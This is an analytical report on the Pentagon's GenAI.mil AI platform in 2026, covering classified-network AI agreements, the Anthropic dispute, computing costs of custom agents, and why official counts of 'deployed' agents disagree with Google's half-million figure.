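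So the department can avoid depending on one company for models and still depend on Google for agents. Most of the existing agents are probably not worth moving. But a unit that relies on an agent should at least keep a copy of the agent's instructions outside the platform, since NIPRGPT's users got no export tool when the Air Force shut it down.

### Classified networks

Everything on GenAI.mil described so far is unclassified. On May 1, 2026, the department announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI products on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some of these companies make models, while others mainly supply the computers that run them. Reflection is a startup that makes open-source models, which customers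 can run on their own machines.

The agreements cover Impact Level 6, where classified data starts, and Level 7, which according to DefenseScoop extends to top secret data. The official list has eight companies, though Martin (2026) counted seven in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*. Martin also wrote that the two levels go no higher than secret, but DefenseScoop's account fits better with the department's plans for top secret networks.

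Although all eight companies had agreements, it was unclear in May whether all of them had permission to operate on the classified networks. The Pentagon did not answer DefenseScoop's questions about it.

Anthropic was not on the list. Yet in February, its model Claude was the only one on the military's classified systems, through a partnership with the software company Palantir, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). In the dispute that kept Claude off GenAI.mil, the Pentagon insisted on the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it normally applies to foreign adversaries.

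In late August a federal district judge called the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic "illegal and baseless", but that did not bring Claude back. Emil Michael said in September that the department had also designated the company under a second law, and that this designation remained in force while a case continued in the federal appeals court in Washington. He said the department had by then moved about 90 percent of its classified work to other suppliers and would finish by the end of the month.

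Michael sensibly concluded from the dispute that the Pentagon should never have relied on a single model. He pointed out that the same problem would have arisen if that model had fallen behind its competitors. The lesson applies equally to GenAI.mil, which had only Gemini for almost nine months.

Giving the whole workforce access on classified networks is a bigger task than moving Claude's old work to other models. On September 22, James Mazol said the department was "going to proliferate frontier models" to its secret and top secret networks and to special access programs, whose information is open only to people specifically cleared for each program. Harper's report of his remarks gave no dates. The CDAO describes GenAI.mil on its website as providing models at IL5 "and above classification levels", but this describes the project's purpose and doesn't show whether the classified versions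 are running.

User-built agents have a less certain place in this plan. Michael said in March that classified networks would come later, which suggests that the department meant to offer Agent Designer there. The May announcement mentions such agents only as evidence of GenAI.mil's popularity, and Mazol spoke of models. It seems that models will come first and that the department has not publicly committed to a date for agents.

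The department has good reason to be slower with agents. If a shared agent on a top secret network revealed its attached files, as it can in Google's commercial product, it could disclose a source's name, and the person asking might not know that the answer was off limits. The department would need to fix this before it let intelligence analysts share agents as freely as contracting staff do. There would still be demand for agents, because much classified work, as Kahn noted, also consists of read-aheads, rigid forms and talking points.

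The CDAO says it has launched Agent Network with US Indo-Pacific Command and expects the first targeting agents within a year. Specialists build these agents in a central project with its own framework, so their progress is a poor guide to when an analyst will be able to build a targeting agent.

### Computing capacity

At the same September conference, Stanley said companies were putting AI into everything. "That scares me, mainly because of capacity," he added. He meant computing power, which he said was scarce across the industry. He wanted to reduce the cost of inference, the computing done each time someone uses a trained model.

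Half a million agents don't necessarily require much computing power. An agent that nobody opens is a few pages of stored text and uses almost none. The sergeant's after-action agent uses about as much as an ordinary chat.

Long attachments use more computing power. Suppose an agent that answers questions about uniforms has a 100,000-token rulebook attached. Google's commercial product reloads attached files on every turn, so if an airman asked five questions, the model would process 500,000 tokens of rules. If the agent instead searched a library and retrieved 1,500 tokens of relevant rules for each question, the total would be 7,500. Suppliers can avoid some of the repeated work by storing text the model has already processed, but retrieving only the relevant rules still uses much less computing power.

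Agents that use tools also call the model several times for one task. If an agent starts with 10,000 tokens and makes four searches that each add 2,000, the software sends the model 10,000 tokens, then 12,000, and so on up to 18,000 for the final answer. The total is 70,000 tokens, seven times as many as in the first call alone. Sub-agents add more calls.

Schedules could matter most, because they let agents run more often than people would bother to start them. If 10,000 agents each ran every hour, they would complete 1.68 million runs a week, many of them producing briefs that nobody reads. The total would be more than nine times the 180,000 weekly sessions that an official reported in April.

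Stanley's answer was to make sure models are "fit for purpose", meaning the right size for the task. Builders on GenAI.mil can already choose between Gemini's Flash and Pro models, and Grok's fast and expert modes offer a similar choice. A builder who is unsure could run ten old cases through both options and keep the smaller model if its answers are just as good.

The smaller model saves no money if its answers need much more correction. Mohammed Husain, the OpenAI official who promised the July launch, told Defense One that the cost per completed task is what matters. Suppose a draft costs 1 cent with a small model and 5 cents with a large one, but the small model's draft needs ten more minutes of correction. At $40 an hour, that correction costs almost $7. Husain also said that the most valuable work takes more tokens. OpenAI sells tokens, so it has a financial interest in that claim,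 but his way of measuring cost is right.

Staff who do not pay for computing power have little reason to save it, and some of their bosses encourage them to use more. One official told Vincent that team members had to run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. The rule makes people practice, as the official intended, but it also uses computing power on work that may not need it. Making the small model the default would probably save more than asking three million people to use computing power carefully.

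### A different approach to agents

Stanley also said in September that the department was looking at changing how it integrates agents and maps their workflows. Harper's article gives no details of the change. Mapping a workflow usually means writing down each step of a job, who does it and what information it requires, before deciding which steps to give to an agent.

For the transport company, the steps might be collecting notes, drafting the report, checking it, getting the commander's signature and acting on the recommendations. The sergeant automated the drafting because Agent Designer made that easy. A map of these steps might show that the report is usually delayed a week because the mechanic's notes arrive late. If so, a shared form would help more than any agent. The Army's chief data and analytics officer said in GovCIO's *Pentagon Officials Say Agentic AI Success Hinges on Data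 Integration* that speed depends less on having the best algorithm than on how easily an agent fits into the work.

Some of the department's projects already start from a process. It has been piloting agents that do the compliance paperwork for an Authorization to Operate. On October 7, it launched a pilot that will use AI to manage how it classifies and handles sensitive information (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). A memo on the program blamed outdated classification procedures for "dysfunction". The classification pilot may be unrelated to Stanley's remarks, but in both projects the department chose one of its own slow procedures and then looked for ways to speed it up with AI.

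This approach suits procedures that cross many offices, because no single clerk can see or change all the steps. It would be too much for an agent that formats one person's weekly report, because drawing the map could take longer than building the agent.

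## November 2026: where the figure of half a million agents comes from and how it fits earlier counts

The claim that defense personnel have deployed more than half a million custom agents comes from a single sentence by Google Public Sector. The sentence introduces a paper that the company offers on a Defense One page, which names Google as the sponsor. The page is undated, but the file name of its preview image includes the digits 261102, which probably stand for November 2, 2026.

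The claim is Google's, and citing it as Defense One's reporting would be a mistake. Companies pay trade publications to run pages like this one. In August, Google and the government arm of the consulting firm Accenture sponsored a similar article on GovExec, a site from the same publisher. That article, *From backlogs to mission impact* (Google Public Sector and Accenture Federal Services, 2026), ends with a notice that GovExec's editorial staff did not write it.

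No public Pentagon statement gives the same number. Google's sentence does not cite an official, date the count or define "deployed". The August article, by contrast, attributed its figure of 1.7 million users to "Pentagon officials". The half-million figure may come from Google's own records or from something an official told the company.

Google has good reasons to want a large number. It supplies Agent Designer, and it wrote the page for leaders who might expand their agencies' use of agents. It also had two new competitors, OpenAI and xAI, which had joined GenAI.mil two months earlier. A unit that relies on fifty agents in Google's software is less likely to switch, and a large total makes Google's tool look like the standard one.

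But Google also runs the software, so it is in a better position than almost anyone to count the agents. The greater risk is that it describes a number wrongly. On a second page it sponsored on Defense One that month, Google gave the same figure of 1.7 million users as Pentagon officials but wrongly called them daily users. The half million is probably a real count too, but "deployed" may be the wrong word for what Google counted.

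### The published counts

Pentagon officials had given several totals before Google's, and they do not form a steadily rising series.

| Date in 2026 | Who gave the figure | Wording | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-April | An unnamed Pentagon official | "over 103,000 agents built" | Breaking Defense |
| May 1 | The Department of War | Personnel were "deploying hundreds of thousands of agents" | Press release by the Department of War |
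| May 14 | Cameron Stanley | The platform "has deployed over 60,000 AI agents" through its "Agent Factory" | Written statement to Congress by Stanley |
| June 30 | Cameron Stanley | More than 100,000 custom agents (a paraphrase) | Edwards, in July |
| November | Google Public Sector | "deployed more than half a million custom agents" | Google's sponsored page on Defense One |

Other documents repeat these figures, which can make them look better supported than they are. In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) quoted the May 1 release, including the least plausible count the department had published, and objected that the department had pointed "only to the quantity of employee AI use" as evidence of success. Her ten questions covered subjects such as contracts, autonomous weapons, surveillance and model testing, but she did not ask how the department counted agents.

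In the middle of the year, Google's sponsored article for AFCEA cited unnamed Pentagon officials as saying that hundreds of thousands of agents had been created. That claim probably came from the same press release. In late September, Harper was still citing the 100,000 agents that Jacob Glassman had announced in April, which suggests that officials had not given reporters a better number since.

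### Whether the counts fit together

The first and last figures fit well. To get from 103,000 agents in mid-April to half a million on November 2, users would have had to build about 397,000 more in 201 days, or about 14,000 a week. In the spring, after the launch week, they had been building between 16,000 and 21,000 a week, depending on whose first-week figure is right.

One would expect the pace to slow slightly once the novelty had worn off, especially as the number of users kept growing. At 14,000 agents a week, only about one in 120 of the platform's 1.7 million users would have to build one each week. So half a million is a plausible total for agents built, even without the Pentagon's confirmation.

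The figures in between are harder to accept. "Hundreds of thousands" means at least 200,000, so users would have had to build another 97,000 agents in about 16 days to reach it by May 1. That is some 42,000 a week, slightly above Google's figure for the launch week and at least twice the pace of the weeks that followed. No new tool or order explains such a jump. At a steady 14,000 a week, the total on May 1 would have been about 135,000.

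Stanley's figure of 60,000 is far too low. He gave it a month after the unnamed official had counted 103,000, and two weeks after his own department had spoken of hundreds of thousands. The press release and his statement to Congress both used a form of "deploy", so a difference in wording cannot explain the gap.

Steady growth would have brought the total to about 250,000 by June 30. His figure for that date, "more than 100,000", does not strictly contradict this or any of the other counts, but someone who knew of 250,000 agents would be unlikely to cite 100,000 at a technology conference. If the total was just above 100,000, growth must have almost stopped for eleven weeks and then picked up to about 22,000 agents a week until November. That is possible but would be odd for a platform that was gaining users throughout the spring.

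### What "deployed" can mean

Some of the confusion comes from the vocabulary. An agent counts as built once a user clicks "Create", even if nobody ever opens it again. It counts as shared once at least one other person can open it. It is in active use if somebody has used it within a stated recent period, such as the past 30 days. "Deployed" has no fixed meaning in this field.

Suppose the transport company has built ten agents. Four were experiments that nobody opened a second time. Three each help one person with a regular task. The other three are open to the whole company, but people stopped using one of them in the summer. So the company has built ten agents and shared three, and five are in active use. A press officer could in good faith give any of these numbers as the number of agents "deployed".

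The announcements use the word in several of these ways. The Department of War said at the launch that users could share agents with teams "for immediate deployment", which suggests that an agent counts as deployed when a team starts working with it. On its second November page, Google wrote that the department had "deployed Gemini across its workforce". Here "deployed" can only mean "made available", since many of those people have never used Gemini.

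The August article uses "deploy" in another sense, to mean moving an agent from a test environment to the platform where people work. It describes four prototype agents that Accenture built in its own test environment, and says defense agencies could replicate such prototypes and deploy them on GenAI.mil. One of the four checks orders for military spare parts and, according to Google Public Sector and Accenture Federal Services, cuts validation from at least 45 minutes to under three minutes. Agents built with Agent Designer are already on GenAI.mil, so by this definition they are deployed from the start.

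Writers also use "deployed", "created" and "built" interchangeably. TechRadar used "deploy" in its headline about the April figure and "create" and "built" in the text. Collins wrote that the Pentagon had "deployed 100,000 agents" when Glassman had said only that people had built them. The AFCEA article changed the press release's "deploying" to "created". Google's use of "deployed" in November is therefore weak evidence that it counted anything narrower than agents built.

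The arithmetic also makes a narrower meaning of "deployed" less likely. If the word means shared, and Stanley's 60,000 in May was a count of shared agents, then users had shared at most 58 percent of the 103,000 or more agents they had built by then. If that percentage was no higher in November, half a million shared agents would require at least 858,000 built ones. Users would have had to build more than 26,000 a week since April, faster than in the spring. That is possible, but it requires much more activity than the simpler reading, and no official has claimed anything like 858,000 agents.

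The figure is even less likely to count agents in active use. Using half a million agents every week would take at least half a million sessions a week, and the last official weekly figure, from April, was 180,000. A monthly count would require fewer sessions per week, but Google's sentence covers the entire period since the tool's "initial rollout", which suggests a running total.

So the half million is most likely the number of agents that users have built since March 10, including tests, abandoned experiments and near-copies. It roughly measures how often people clicked "Create", not how many agents the department relies on.

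Google may well be able to supply that second number. Elizabeth Moon, a managing director at Google Public Sector, wrote in June that a feature called Agent Registry gives administrators of Gemini for Government "complete visibility into active agents" and the data those agents draw on. Moon gave no total, but if the feature works this way on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon could publish the number of agents in active use without a survey.

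### Why the official counts disagree

Nobody has publicly explained the differences between the official figures, so any explanation is partly conjecture. The best-supported explanation is that officials kept using old numbers.

Some figures in Stanley's statement to Congress appear to be out of date. The statement gives 1.2 million users, although the department had announced over 1.3 million two weeks earlier. It also gives more than 30,000 trained personnel, not far above the 26,000 in a news summary from March. The figure for agents would also fit if it were equally old, because the total would have passed 60,000 in late March. Staff often prepare written testimony well before a hearing, and somebody may have forgotten to update that paragraph.

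Other statements often used old numbers. According to AFCEA, Hegseth said in June that the platform had attracted more than 1.3 million users. That was the figure from May 1, and the CDAO announced more than 1.6 million in June. He also cited more than 77 million prompts, well above the 57 million reported in May, so his staff had apparently updated one number and not the other. Stanley's figure of "more than 100,000" agents on June 30 may also be the April count, by then eleven weeks old.

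Stanley's 60,000 were probably agents built by users, and "Agent Factory" may be an internal name for Agent Designer. He could have been counting something different, since his statement never mentions Agent Designer and does not explain what the Agent Factory is. Glassman had said in April that the CDAO was releasing agents of its own, and the Agent Factory could be the team or tool behind them. But 60,000 agents in the nine weeks since Agent Designer launched would be more than 900 a day, far too many for a central team to build and check.

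Outdated numbers cannot explain the figure in the May 1 release, because it was too high. A writer may have changed "over a hundred thousand" to "hundreds of thousands" by mistake.

More specifically, the writer may have mistaken sessions for agents. The release lists over 1.3 million users, tens of millions of prompts and hundreds of thousands of agents. Later in May, CDO Magazine reported 1.3 million users, more than 57 million prompts and more than 870,000 agent sessions. The two lists match item by item if "agents" in the release should have been "agent sessions". Someone could also loosely describe a session as "deploying" an agent. However, an official had already counted 1.1 million sessions in April, which makes the 870,000 figure doubtful and weakens this theory. Google's half million cannot come from the same mistake, because by either count there had been far more sessions than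 that by the end of May.

Deleted agents could account for some of the gap between June and November, because a running total includes them and a count of existing agents does not. Edwards wrote that the platform "supports" more than 100,000 agents, which could refer to those that still existed. If users had built 250,000 by then, they would have had to delete well over half. That seems unlikely, because the department has no public rule requiring them to delete agents, and keeping an unused one causes its owner no trouble.

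Google's total probably leaves out the custom GPTs that staff have been able to make in ChatGPT since August 31. A Pentagon total that included them could be higher than Google's without either being wrong.

Copies help explain how the total could reach half a million, though not why the official counts disagree. If 200 people at a workshop like the one at Tinker Air Force Base each build the agent for the dress rules, the platform gains 200 nearly identical agents in an hour. Highland reported that a Google representative called the Tinker event the best-attended in-person training workshop the company had held for the department, so there had been others. One good shared agent would answer the same questions about uniforms, though the airmen may have learned a lot from building their own.

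### Half a million agents and half a million people

Google's count of agents is easy to confuse with the half a million power users that James Mazol had reported six weeks earlier. Many power users may never have built an agent, because the ordinary chatbot is enough for most drafting. Some people who built one in March may have stopped using the platform.

There is no strong reason to suspect that a copywriter at Google made this mistake and reported Mazol's count of people as a count of agents. "Custom agents" is a specific phrase, and the total fits the growth since April without any such mix-up. The mistake is still possible, since the company's error about daily users shows that its marketing texts are not always careful.

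The number of people who have built an agent is not public, but it is almost certainly lower than half a million, since some people make several. If builders made four agents each on average, 125,000 people would have built half a million agents. That is about 7 percent of the 1.7 million who had used the platform.
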